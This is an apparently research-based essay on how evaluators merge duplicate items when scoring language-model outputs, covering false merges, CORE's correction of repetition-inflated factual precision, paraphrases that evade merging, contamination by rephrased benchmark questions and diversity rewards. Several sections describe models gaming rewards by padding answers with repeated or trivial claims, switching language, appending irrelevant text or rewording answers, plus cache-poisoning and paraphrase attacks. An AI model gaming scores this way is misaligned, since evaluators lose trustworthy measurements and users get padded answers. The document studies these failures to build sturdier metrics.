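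Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, measured how surrounding text affects encoders. They altered one sentence in an English text and checked whether encoders placed the original closer to its translation than the altered version. Averaged over 14 encoders, accuracy was 15–16% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences, although only one sentence changed in both cases. The test compares texts across languages, so the drop may differ in size for lists in one language.

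Negation was the easiest change to detect in these tests but among the hardest in *Sentence Smith*. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a given kind of difference will always be detected.

Deleting the template before comparing the reports removes much of the problem. This may also help models that read both items together, because programs for the same task share a lot of text and an NLI model put nearly all of them in one group.

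### General items absorbed by specific ones

A rule that accepts entailment in one direction merges "The login page stores passwords as plain text" with "The login page handles passwords badly", because the first statement entails the second. The merge loses little if the second statement is only a vaguer version of the first. But if the second was also prompted by another fault, such as the page accepting one-letter passwords, the merge removes the only trace of that fault.

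A loose threshold can also merge general items with specific ones, even without a one-way rule. Deng applied the classifiers for six models to sentence pairs with NLI labels. On average, paraphrases scored highest, followed by pairs where one sentence entails the other, then neutral pairs and contradictions. If a judge's scores follow this order, lowering its threshold will tend to merge pairs with one-way entailment before unrelated pairs.

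### What over-merging costs

Suppose one system finds six separate faults in a single function and another finds one fault in each of six files. If a loose merging rule put the first system's similarly worded faults into two groups, that system would score 2 and the other would score 6, although both found six faults. Training on this score could teach a system to stop after one or two faults in a function and look elsewhere.

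Merging a claim with its negation also conceals contradictions. If a report states that a drug lowers blood pressure and later that it doesn't, the two statements become one item, and whether that item is marked true depends on which sentence represents the group. Measured by semantic entropy, a model that answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time would look completely certain.

False merges can also make a model seem more repetitive than it is. Si and colleagues' 4,000 ideas fell to about 200, which could have reflected both the model's repetition and the 0.8 threshold.

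### Checking whether the repetition is real

To tell false merges from real repeats, an evaluator can show reviewers a random sample of the discarded items, each beside the earlier items it matched. If none of those matches expresses the same idea, the rule probably made a false merge. Reviewers should also check some earlier items that scored just below the threshold, because the discarded item may repeat one that the test missed.

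For example, suppose reviewers checked 200 of the 3,800 discarded ideas and found that 60 were new. That is 30%, or about 1,140 of the 3,800, which would raise the distinct count from 200 to about 1,340, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,100 to 1,580. The model would still repeat itself a lot, but it would have produced almost seven times as many distinct ideas as originally counted.

A control list of items known to be different can show how much the rule shrinks a list by mistake. The list could contain one idea from each of several hundred papers on the same topic, rewritten to match the length and format of the model's ideas. Every merge in this list is false. The control must have as many items as the list it is compared with, because longer lists have more false merges. If 400 control ideas fell to 250 and 400 of the model's ideas fell to 120, the gap would be good evidence of real repetition,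 but the loss of 150 control ideas would also show that the rule was far too loose.

A second automatic test can reduce the number of merges that people have to review. Deng tried such a test on a collection of 2,222 sentences, some of which had a counterpart with nearly the same words but a different meaning. When a query's correct match had one of these counterparts, cosine similarity ranked the correct match first 47% of the time. This rose to 83% when a classifier that reads the query and a candidate together rechecked the ten closest candidates.

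The second test was less reliable when the collection contained the misleading twin but not the correct match. Cosine similarity accepted a wrong match for 99% of these queries, and the second test still accepted one for 45%. People would therefore still need to check a sample of the merges that pass the second test.

### False merges that someone provokes

One party sometimes gains when a rival's count falls, as in a contest that pays the first team to report each distinct fault. A team could submit a vague report early, and under a loose merge rule its rivals' specific reports might then count as repeats. If the rule uses connected components, the vague report could also join several of a rival's separate findings into one group.

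Attackers can exploit similar collisions in semantic caches. *Similarity Is Not Validity* describes poisoning attacks that make ordinary questions match a stored entry whose answer is wrong for them. Contests that merge generated items are open to similar attacks whenever one participant's text can affect how the merging rule treats another's.

Merging each team's items separately removes that opportunity, but a contest that pays only for the first report has to compare items across teams. It can have a person review every merge that would deny a team credit, and give a general report no credit for specific faults it doesn't state.

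### Graded measures as an alternative

An evaluator could avoid yes-or-no merges by using a graded measure, such as average distance or the Vendi score. Sameness comes in degrees, and a graded measure keeps information about those degrees that a yes-or-no verdict discards. In Deng's tests, models from different developers ranked even the true paraphrases in a similar order, with a correlation of about 0.6.

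But a graded measure is still affected by errors in the similarities it uses. With gte-base's scores for the polar bear sentences, the Vendi score counts the original and its paraphrase as 1.35 items and the original and its negation as 1.14. Adding a reworded claim therefore raises the score more than adding a contradictory one.

Similarity from a shared topic also lowers the count more as the list grows. If every pair of different ideas has a similarity of 0.7, 10 ideas count as 3.2 and 20 count as 4.2, so doubling the number of ideas raises the count by only one.

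Replacing cosine similarity with a judge's verdicts could help, but it may leave the Vendi score undefined. The score uses the logarithm of each eigenvalue of the similarity matrix, and for the chain of three launch dates, one eigenvalue is negative.

Graded scores are a bigger problem when the task needs a whole number of items. A contest that pays for each fault has to decide which reports earn a payment, and a fact-checker has to know which claims to check. A score of 3.2 doesn't identify them, even when rounded to 3. With a merge rule, a developer can argue that two merged items should be separate, but a graded score offers no individual decision to correct. Graded scores work better for comparing how varied two systems' answers to the same prompts are, provided that the lists are equally long and the same encoder scores both.

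## Inflating factual precision by repetition, and the CORE correction

An evaluator who never merges items avoids false merges but gives credit for every restatement. Jiang and colleagues measured how much this credit raises factual precision, and how much of the increase disappears when a selection step called CORE removes overlapping claims.

### Scoring a text claim by claim

FActScore is one of the metrics that Jiang and colleagues call *decompose-then-verify*. A language model splits the text into claims, usually one sentence at a time, and a checker then looks up each claim. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, checks claims against web search results instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites vague references and checks that each claim is relevant.

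Splitting works sentence by sentence, so a fact stated in five sentences produces at least five claims. A writer can inflate precision by repeating one safe fact or by adding trivial claims true of almost anyone, such as that the person breathes.

Prompting alone can inflate factual precision. A model's ordinary biography of Adil Rami, a French footballer, scored 81.5%. When asked to state something obviously true about him and repeat it in paraphrased sentences, the model wrote that he is a professional football player, is part of a football squad and plays in a football league. This output scored 100%.

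### Choosing which claims to check

CORE comes between the splitting and the checking. It gives each claim i a weight wᵢ and chooses the claims with the greatest total weight, on the condition that no chosen claim entails another. If xᵢ is 1 for a chosen claim and 0 for the rest, the problem is to

maximise Σ wᵢxᵢ, subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or j entails i.

Splitters sometimes add claims that aren't in the text, so a further condition requires a minimum share of the chosen claims to follow from their source sentences. The checker then looks up only the chosen claims. The weights affect which claims are chosen, but each chosen claim counts equally in the score.

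When all items have equal weight, CORE finds the largest set in which no item entails another. For the earlier report with nine specific faults and one general statement, it would keep the nine faults, whatever order the items came in.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-sentence text about Rami that splits into nine claims. Only the claim that he is a centre-forward is false, so the text scores 89%. CORE keeps four claims: that he is a professional, a football player, a centre-forward and a member of a football squad. Three of these are true, so the score falls to 75%. These four still overlap somewhat, because any centre-forward in football is a football player. Dropping "football player" would lower the score to 67%.

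### Why the weights matter

The table lists four claims about the astronaut Michael Collins that show how equal weights can go wrong. Each claim entails all those below it, so CORE can keep only one. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Equal weight | Assumed probability for a random person | Weight by surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969 | 1 | 0.00004 | 10.1 |
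| He was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 | 1 | 0.00005 | 9.9 |
| He was the Command Module Pilot | 1 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| He was a pilot | 1 | 0.01 | 4.6 |

With equal weights, any of the four gives a total of 1, so the software may keep "He was a pilot" and discard the rest. A text with the wrong year for the mission would then get full credit.

CORE instead weights a claim by how surprising it is to someone who knows only some obvious facts about the subject:

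w(c) = −log P(c, given the obvious facts).

For biographies, the obvious facts come from nine templates, including "is a person", "breathes" and "is famous". A language model trained to estimate how probable one statement is given another does this for the claim and each obvious fact separately. CORE uses the highest of these probabilities, which gives the claim the lowest of the possible weights.

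A claim can't be more probable than one it entails. If the probabilities are accurate, a more specific claim therefore never weighs less than a vaguer one that follows from it, and CORE keeps the full claim about Collins. But if one detail is wrong, the writer then gets no credit. If the text gave the wrong year, factual precision would be 75% if all four claims were checked, but 0% if only the most specific were checked, although the rest of that claim is true.

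Equal weights also favour splitting claims as finely as possible. For example, "has excellent communication and interpersonal skills" counts as one claim if CORE keeps it whole, or two if CORE keeps the halves. When CORE weights claims by surprise, it keeps the combined claim only if that claim is less likely than the product of the halves' probabilities. People who communicate well probably tend to have good interpersonal skills too, so the combined claim is more likely than that product and CORE would keep the halves.

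The same rule penalises a text that covers every possibility. Suppose a text states that a coin landed both heads and tails, and the splitter returns this combined claim and each half. With equal weights, the halves are kept and one of them must be true, so the text scores 50%. Weighting by surprise keeps the combined claim instead, because it is impossible, and the text scores 0%. This works only if the splitter returns the combined claim, since neither half entails the other and both would otherwise stay.

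To remove trivial claims, CORE subtracts a small amount from every weight and caps the weight of any claim that an obvious fact entails, so that those claims' weights fall below zero. The formula in the appendix of Jiang and colleagues' paper appears to have the condition reversed. As printed, it would discard the informative claims and keep the trivial ones. The software presumably did the opposite, since trivial texts lost most of their credit in the experiments.

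### What happened to padded texts

Jiang and colleagues selected 1,024 people with Wikipedia pages and set aside about a tenth of them for testing. They wrote some short repetitive texts and some short trivial ones about five people, and had Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, produce more in each style. They then fine-tuned Mistral and the much older GPT-2 on these texts so that an ordinary request for a biography would produce padding.

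One example in the appendix contains about twenty sentences on where the actor Emmett Skilton was born, with phrases such as "hails from New Zealand", "a native of New Zealand" and "first saw the light of day in New Zealand". The trivial examples include "Adil Rami can move."

The table gives the scores for Mistral's texts. The second row uses a different prompt that splits sentences more finely.

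| Subject and metric | Normal | With CORE | Repetitive | With CORE | Trivial | With CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0% | 49.6% | 78.0% | 21.9% | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Biographies, FActScore with finer splitting | 53.9% | 48.3% | 78.1% | 26.0% | 75.9% | 43.6% |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7% | 61.3% | 80.6% | 14.5% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5% | 79.7% | 87.9% | 26.4% | 88.7% | 40.4% |
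| Geography, FActScore | 79.9% | 78.3% | 84.9% | 32.7% | 86.7% | 53.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4% | 71.3% | 87.3% | 1.8% | 83.6% | 4.2% |

Without CORE, both kinds of padding score higher than normal writing in every row. Repetition raises the score most for biographies, by 24 points with FActScore, and least for medicine, by about 4 points, where normal text already scored 83.4%. With CORE, both kinds of padding score lower than normal writing in every row, usually by a wide margin. The smallest gap is 4.7 points, for biographies with trivial padding and finer splitting.

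Repetition raises factual precision only if the model can generate at least one true fact to repeat. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored 35.4%, while its trivial ones scored 82.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned too little about the people.

CORE also lowered the scores of normal biographies, from 54.0% to 49.6%. Splitters create overlapping claims even when the writer doesn't, because "professional football player" can become "professional", "football player" and "plays football". The score fell because the claims CORE removed were true more often than the ones it kept.

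### Hiding errors behind repetition

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether padding could hide real errors. They extracted the supported claims from clean biographies, made each one false with probability one half, and had a model merge the results into new texts. These texts scored 47.7%, close to the expected 50%. They then appended sentences from the padding models. The table shows the results with repetitive sentences.

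| Text | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Corrupted | 47.7% | 41.0% |
| Corrupted, plus 2 sentences | 50.3% | 42.1% |
| Plus 4 | 52.0% | 42.2% |
| Plus 6 | 53.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus 8 | 55.3% | 43.1% |
| Plus 10 | 56.2% | 43.0% |

Under plain FActScore, corrupting a biography lowered its score by 6.3 points, and adding ten repetitive sentences to the corrupted version raised it by 8.5. Eight were enough to lift it above the clean version. With CORE, corruption lowered the score by 8.6 points, and ten repetitive sentences raised it by only 2.0. Trivial sentences had a similar effect, raising the plain score to 57.0% and the score with CORE to 42.2%.

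This is better evidence about realistic padding than the table of fully padded texts, because a system trained on factual precision might well learn to add a few safe sentences to an otherwise normal answer.

### How much of the correction comes from merging

Merging repeated claims doesn't always correct an inflated precision score. The biography that repeats "Biden is a human" would still score 100% after a perfect merge, because one true claim would remain. CORE avoids this by dropping the claim as trivial.

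The Skilton example has the same structure, except that a birthplace isn't trivial. Suppose each of Mistral's repetitive biographies restated a single fact, which was true in 78% of them. Merging would leave one claim per text and an average score of 78%. The reported average with CORE was 21.9%, so either the texts were more varied than this or the weights had a large effect.

More varied texts could explain the reported fall from 78.0% to 21.9%. If a text has 16 wordings of one true claim and four different false claims, it scores 80%. Merging the wordings leaves one true claim out of five, or 20%. Jiang and colleagues also designed their handwritten repetitive examples to encourage lists of alternatives for uncertain facts, which would add different false claims.

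The weights could also cause the fall. One sentence about Skilton says that he "was born and raised in New Zealand". This claim entails that he was born there and is more surprising, so CORE would select it over the shorter claim. If the source confirmed only his birthplace, the text would go from mostly supported claims to a single unsupported one.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports results for merging with equal weights or for weighting without merging. The trivial texts don't separate the two effects either, because the prompt that produced them also allowed repetition. Running CORE with equal weights on the same texts would show how much merging contributes, especially if the results included the number of claims left in each text.

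That number matters because CORE can discard every claim in a trivial text, leaving no claims to divide by. The score for GPT-2's trivial biographies fell from 82.2% to 0.7%, which suggests that texts with no remaining claims were scored as zero. Zero is a reasonable score for an empty biography, but such zeros can dominate an average. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods and found that leaving out responses with no claims raised one method's precision from 0.10 to 0.78.

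The choice of entailment model seems to matter little for ordinary text. The CORE scores of Mistral's ordinary biographies correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 across three NLI models. The repetitive texts would have been a more demanding test, because ordinary text contains fewer repeats, so models that classify rewordings differently could still give it similar scores. A correlation would also miss a difference that shifted every score by the same amount.

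The models that padded those texts learned from examples that exploit plain factual precision, not CORE, and most of their rewordings are simple. The results therefore show that CORE resists ordinary repetition, but not how it would handle paraphrases chosen because the entailment model fails to match them.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE may not stop every attack and that its results depend on the models it uses for entailment and probability. They also judged it by whether poor texts scored lower, because they considered human judgments of factual precision hard to obtain. Their results are good evidence that padding raises scores less under CORE, but weaker evidence that the corrected scores are accurate. In medicine, for example, CORE lowered the score of normal text by 12 points, and there are no human labels to show whether that was right.

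### Repetition in recall-based scores

Some metrics add a measure of recall to discourage very short answers. SAFE and the later VeriScore, which extracts only claims a source could verify, both use a score called F1@K. If a text has T claims and the source supports S of them, precision is P = S/T and recall is R = min(1, S/K), where K is a target number of supported claims. The score is 2PR/(P + R).

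Rewordings of a supported claim raise S, so they raise recall as well as precision. If K is 20, the text with 6 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.40. Adding ten rewordings of a supported claim doubles the score to 0.80.

A smaller example comes from *FactReasoner* (2025), which reports a precision of 0.43 and an F1@K of 0.57 for a response with K = 7. These figures fit 6 supported claims out of 14. Repeating one supported claim in different words would raise the precision to 0.47 and the F1@K to 0.64.

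Amatya and colleagues confirm that VeriScore credits supported claims even when they are repeated or irrelevant. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision for methods that gave long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on more general requests. The true effect is probably smaller, because only 55% of the removals they could check against two agreeing annotators were right. A relevance filter also wouldn't catch a relevant claim stated twice, and they don't report how often models repeat themselves.

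FactGRPO, one of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, includes the term S/(1 + T) in its reward, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The 1 prevents division by zero, but it also means that repetition increases the term when every claim is supported. A text with one supported claim scores 0.50 on this term, and a text with ten wordings of that claim scores 0.91. Amatya and colleagues found that the reward rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims. Repeated claims should raise this term in the same way, although a separate term for relevance might offset some of the gain.

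### How newer metrics handle duplicates

Recall is harder to inflate if it counts facts from a fixed list instead of claims in the text. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) give a model a list of claims, with no duplicates allowed, and ask it to write a text that includes them and adds nothing else. Recall is the share of listed claims that appear in the text, so repeating one doesn't raise it. Precision is the share of the text's claims that match the list, so repeating a listed claim in different words can raise it. In tasks where the model may choose which claims to include, precision is the only score.

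*Beyond Precision* (2026) applies a similar idea to open questions, which come without a list of reference facts. It extracts these facts from documents retrieved for the question and measures how many of them the response covers. Restating a covered fact shouldn't raise this score either, although duplicate reference facts need merging if several documents contain the same fact. Precision is again a separate measure based on the response's claims.

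*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) removes duplicates as part of computing precision. It represents each fact as a subject, relation and object, with optional qualifiers for details such as dates. It counts the main fact and each qualifier as separate units, and counts a repeated unit only once.

The paper's example is a sentence saying that Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won the Campeonato Paulista and the Copa do Brasil. The system may extract each title as a separate fact and repeat "played for Corinthians" with both, producing four units, only three of them distinct. If the source supported everything except the Copa do Brasil win, the score would be 75% without merging the duplicates and 67% after merging them.

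Liu and colleagues tested the effect of merging on 157 biographies by ChatGPT, using five models to run the metric. The average error against human scores ranged from 0.079 to 0.085 with merging and from 0.082 to 0.088 without it. The improvement was small but appeared with all five models.

This test provides little evidence about deliberate repetition, because the duplicates Liu and colleagues discuss come from the extraction step. The human scores are also shares of supported facts, counting facts the writer repeated each time they appear. Merging appears to require matching text, so "played for Corinthians" and "was a Corinthians player" would probably count as two units.

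The next table compares the measures on the text with 10 distinct claims, 6 of them supported, before and after the writer adds 10 rewordings of one supported claim. For He and colleagues' score, it assumes the model received 10 claims and included 6 of them. For TriQua, it assumes each claim is one unit.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| F1@K with K = 20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
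| FactGRPO's term S/(1 + T) | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| He and colleagues' F1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| TriQua, if the rewordings produce different units | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| TriQua, if they produce identical units | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| CORE with equal weights and perfect entailment | 0.60 | 0.60 |

CORE and TriQua can both remove the entire gain from repetition, but CORE needs an entailment model that recognises reworded claims, while TriQua needs its extraction step to give those claims the same form. TriQua's method is simpler and less likely to merge different facts, but a writer could probably defeat it by using ordinary synonyms.

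### Padding without claims

Giving the whole text a single score avoids counting claims but doesn't prevent padding. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that rate how well a summary agrees with its source. They appended to summaries either the fragment "the document discusses" or a sentence asserting that the summary matches the document, neither of which adds facts about the subject.

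For most metrics based on specially trained models, the additions raised scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting real errors did. In one hand-picked example, the score for a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76. Merging can't help with these metrics because they have no list of claims to merge.

The additions barely affected a prompted GPT-4o-mini, but Ramprasad and Wallace found that it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. It rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate, but in about 3% when the source contradicted well-known facts and the unsupported summary was true.

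## Paraphrases that escape merging

Once an evaluator merges equivalent items, plain repetition no longer raises the count. A writer can still inflate it with rewordings that the pairwise test fails to match, and each test misses different kinds of rewording.

| Pairwise test | Rewording that can defeat it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | the same content in distant wording | an exam question and its Chinese translation |
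| Bidirectional entailment | a harmless added detail | "in Fort Lauderdale" / "in Fort Lauderdale, Florida" |
| Equivalence judge or trained classifier | a new reason or framing | two recommendations of Bellroy wallets, each with its own reasons |

Nighojkar and Licato give an example in which their NLI model didn't treat two sentences about a court order as equivalent. Both sentences mentioned Fort Lauderdale, but only one named the state, Florida.

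Adding a new reason is the most versatile of the three because it can get a paraphrase past every test. The original item does not entail the extra claims, a long explanation lowers the cosine similarity, and a judge prompted to check for added value can count the reason as such. It is also the hardest to call padding, since some readers want the reasons.

### Accidental and selected misses

Every test fails to merge some rewordings by accident. If it misses 10% of them, a writer who adds one rewording without checking raises the count by 0.1 on average. A writer who can run the test and keep only the misses needs about 10 tries to raise the count by one. If the errors are independent, the next rewording takes about 100 tries, because the test must fail to match it with either wording already in the list, and the one after that takes about 1,000.

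That would make it hard to inflate the count, but a trick that works repeatedly removes the difficulty. If a judge separates two recommendations whenever one gives a new reason, the tenth rewording is as easy to produce as the first.

A model can also learn such tricks in training. If explaining every answer helps keep repeats from being merged and so earns more reward, the model can learn to do so.

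### The Adversarial Paraphrasing Task

Nighojkar and Licato paid people in 2021 to search for distant rewordings. Participants saw a sentence and had to write another with the same meaning but a structure as different as possible. An NLI model checked that each sentence entailed the other, and a learned similarity measure called BLEURT, whose scores usually run from −2.2 to 1.1, checked how alike they looked. The payment in dollars was

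m / (1 + e^(5b))²,

where b is the BLEURT score and m is 1 if the sentences entailed each other and 0 otherwise. An equivalent sentence earned 25 cents at a BLEURT score of 0 and 99 cents at −1. A button showed participants what their sentence would earn before they submitted it, so they could keep revising.

An attempt to reword a sentence passed if the NLI model found entailment in both directions and the BLEURT score was at most 0.5. People passed on 53% of their attempts and succeeded at least once for 75% of the 1,631 sentences.

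The researchers also trained T5, a small text-generating model, on the task and gave it up to 50 tries per sentence. On sentences from news articles, only 6% of its attempts passed, but it succeeded at least once on 56% of the sentences. An evaluator who looked only at the 6% would have greatly underestimated how often the model could succeed through repeated attempts.

Nighojkar and Licato then tested a paraphrase detector on everything the participants had written, including the failed attempts. Its F1 was 0.75, below the 0.78 it would have scored by calling every pair a paraphrase. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.22. That coefficient was only 0.36 on an ordinary set of news sentences, so large differences in wording explain only part of the detector's poor performance.

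Adding 3,746 of the human-written pairs to the training data raised the coefficient on held-out pairs from 0.22 to 0.44, and adding T5's pairs as well raised it to 0.53. Because the held-out pairs came from the same task, this shows that a detector can learn to recognise a known kind of evasion, but it is weaker evidence that the detector would recognise a new kind.

The task doesn't test bidirectional entailment, because a pair passed only if the NLI model would merge it. The model also wrongly accepted "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent to "Break a leg!" and wrongly rejected the harmless "Florida". The 75% is therefore evidence that people can find rewordings with low similarity scores, which matters most for tests that rely on similarity. The figure also depends on BLEURT's cut-off of 0.5, which doesn't correspond to any particular cosine threshold.

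### Small changes that alter an entailment label

Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested entailment more directly. They took sentence pairs that an NLI model had labelled correctly and used a language model to reword the second sentence in five ways. They kept a rewording only if the same NLI model predicted that it and the original entailed each other. Then they replaced the original with each remaining rewording and ran the NLI model again.

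On MNLI, the collection the models had trained on, at least one of the five rewordings changed the label for 12.9% of the pairs, averaged across six models. On other collections the average was 23.7%, or about 20% if weighted by the number of pairs the models had first labelled correctly. Two annotators checked 100 rewordings and judged 99% of them equivalent to the originals, so changes in meaning can't explain much of the effect.

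The more relevant figure for merging is the 13.4% of correct "entailment" labels that changed on MNLI. If each rewording had the same independent chance of changing a label, that chance would be about 3%, and 76% of the labels would change at least once in 50 rewordings. The real share would probably be below 76%, because some pairs' labels change more easily than others.

These results also show intransitive verdicts. The NLI model labeled A as entailing B, and B and a rewording of B as entailing each other, but it did not label A as entailing the rewording. If the list contains all three, connected components can still join the rewording to A through B, provided that the model also labels B as entailing A. A writer who wants A and the rewording counted separately can leave B out.

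We can't estimate from this study how often bidirectional entailment misses a paraphrase, because the study checks only one direction between A and the rewording, and its filter removes any rewording that the model failed to match with the original. The removed rewordings are the ones that would be most useful to a writer trying to inflate a count.

Arakelyan and colleagues also found that the rewordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals, so an embedding test would have matched most of them. The NLI models were less confident when a rewording changed the label, so a lower threshold, or human review of uncertain pairs, might catch some of these misses.

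### Rephrased benchmark questions

The most thorough searches for undetected rewordings come from work on contamination, where a model's training data includes questions from the test later used to evaluate it. Developers try to remove these questions by comparing the training data with the test, often looking for shared sequences of words. This pairwise comparison can miss reworded questions, which can then raise the model's score.

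Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, automated the search for paraphrases that escape detection. A language model such as GPT-4 rewrites a test question, a detector compares it with the original, and the loop repeats until the detector finds no match or reaches the maximum number of tries. To avoid shared strings, they also changed the format of large numbers and swapped abbreviations for full terms.

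They then trained models on the reworded questions and tested them on the originals. Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model from Meta, rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. These gains are good evidence that the rewordings kept the content, because training on questions with different content would be unlikely to help this much.

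Embeddings placed a reworded history question close to its original, but also close to other questions on the same subject. Most encoders can't match a translation to its original unless they were trained on several languages. For programs, Yang and colleagues point to dead code, which is instructions that never run. Adding it changes the text but rarely what the program does.

Their own detector uses embeddings to find the training examples closest to each test question, then uses a strong language model to check whether any of them is a rewording. In CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by GPT-3.5, it found rewordings of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. These rewordings appear to be unintentional, so missed matches can be common even when no one is searching for them. The detector would still miss a translated question if the encoder failed to retrieve it, as would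 any search limited to nearest neighbours.

Later practice combines several checks. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes searching for exact matches, then for shared eight-word sequences, then for pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95, with a language model as a further check. A rewording that has a similarity below 0.75 and shares no eight-word sequence would still escape.

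No published attack seems to directly target the grouping of items before a count. The nearest is *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), which searches for rewordings of a paper's abstract that raise the score a model reviewer gives it. That attack changes a quality score rather than a judgment of whether two texts are equivalent. The evidence on how merge rules perform under pressure is therefore indirect, and the most relevant evidence comes from training.

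### What models learn when variety earns a reward

Li and colleagues trained models with DARLING, which multiplies each response's quality score by its diversity score. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and a response's diversity score is the share of the other seven that their classifier judges different from it.

Suppose all eight responses recommend the same shop and are equally good. If the classifier matches them all, every diversity score is zero. If one response gives an unusual reason for the same recommendation and the classifier matches it with none of the others, it scores 7/7 for diversity and each of the others scores 1/7, so it gets seven times the reward of any other response.

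For comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a simpler measure, the share of four-word sequences in a response that appear in none of the others. On competition mathematics, the model learned to exploit this measure by writing in another language or commenting on how hard the problem had been. In one example, it added notes after its final answer about what it had learned and which similar problems it was ready for. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% when trained on correctness alone and 26.9% when trained with a classifier made for mathematics.

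A separate experiment used general requests and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard training algorithm divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, and Li and colleagues tried it with and without this step. The table shows how many of ten responses on NoveltyBench were distinct.

| Reward | Distinct count, rewards rescaled | Distinct count, not rescaled | Distinct four-word sequences, not rescaled |
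|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.08 | 2.28 | 94.1% |
| Quality × new word sequences | 2.79 | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| Quality × classifier | 3.35 | 5.49 | 96.0% |

Before this training, the model had a distinct count of 5.28, and 93.9% of its word sequences were distinct. After being rewarded for new word sequences, it had more varied wording but about a third fewer distinct responses. We would expect this if the model had learned to reword its answers instead of finding new ones, though training on quality alone also lowers the count.

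The classifier did better, with 5.49 against 3.59, but most of its advantage depended on dropping the rescaling. When both methods kept it, the gap was only 0.56. The classifier mainly prevented a loss of variety, since 5.49 is barely above the original 5.28.

NoveltyBench counts groups with another classifier trained on the same human labels, so the result is also not independent proof that the classifier used in training rewarded real differences. If adding a new reason makes one classifier count two repeats of an answer as different, it could easily have the same effect on the other. Training would then raise the benchmark score without adding distinct answers.

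This problem doesn't affect the mathematics results, because a program checks the final answers and rewording can't raise the score. With 128 attempts per problem, the model trained with the classifier solved 61.0% of problems at least once, compared with 53.4% for training on correctness alone and 54.5% for new word sequences. Some of the gain reflects better accuracy on each attempt, but it is evidence that the reward did more than produce rewordings, at least in mathematics.

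*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports similar gaming. A model rewarded for correct final answers and for diversity learned to solve the problem and then add random text. The researchers tried multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model switched to adding text that looked related to the prompt. The gaming stopped when a reward model rated the whole response instead of only the final answer.

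*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) builds several defences into the reward. The model writes one response in each of six numbered roles, and each response earns credit for its distance from the nearest of the other five, calculated as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2. It earns this credit only if it meets a quality standard set by the original model. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, a change of language and odd formatting.

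A good rewording of a good answer passes all these checks. If the new wording lowers its similarity to the nearest response from 0.95 to 0.80, the diversity term rises from 0.025 to 0.10, even if the answer is the same. Average embedding distance was 0.482 after the training, compared with 0.274 for the strongest earlier method tested. But embedding distance was also the reward, so this result has the same weakness as the NoveltyBench result.

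A simpler test is more convincing because the names of shades leave little room for paraphrase. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training.

Rewarding distance can also fail over longer runs. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) tested such a reward on groups of models that respond to each other for 200 rounds. Measured diversity rose, but the reward didn't sustain what the researchers regarded as non-degenerate diversity.

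### The two Bellroy answers

The wallet example shows how hard it can be to tell paraphrases that inflate the count from real variety. Before training with DARLING, the model recommended Amazon in all four sampled responses. Afterwards it named three shops, recommending Bellroy twice for different reasons. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy responses as distinct, but they don't show how the classifier labeled them.

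Two other examples follow the same pattern. When asked to pick a number from 1 to 100, the original model chose 53 four times, while the trained one chose 53, 73, 67 and 53 again. When asked for a random animal, the original chose a quokka every time, while the trained model chose an axolotl, a narwhal and two quokkas. In each case the number of different answers rose from one to three, though counting differences in the explanations as well could raise it to four.

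Most of the improvement in these examples is therefore real. The explanations are harder to assess. Both responses that chose 53 mention a secure random number generator, which adds little for someone who wanted a number, but one of the quokka responses gives several facts about where the animals live.

Training may have encouraged these explanations because they keep the classifier from merging repeated answers, or because the quality score favours fuller answers. An evaluator could check by reducing every response to its core answer and counting the distinct answers again. If the classifier's count rose much more during training than the count of core answers, the explanations would account for the difference.

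### Countermeasures and the false merges they add

Reducing each item to a standard form, such as only the name of the shop or the shade, prevents new reasons and framing from raising the count. But it falsely merges items that differ only in something the form leaves out. If fault reports keep only the function and the type of fault, a date parser that mishandles both leap years and time zones would count as having one fault instead of two. Adding a field for the cause would separate them, but a writer could then reword the cause to avoid a merge.

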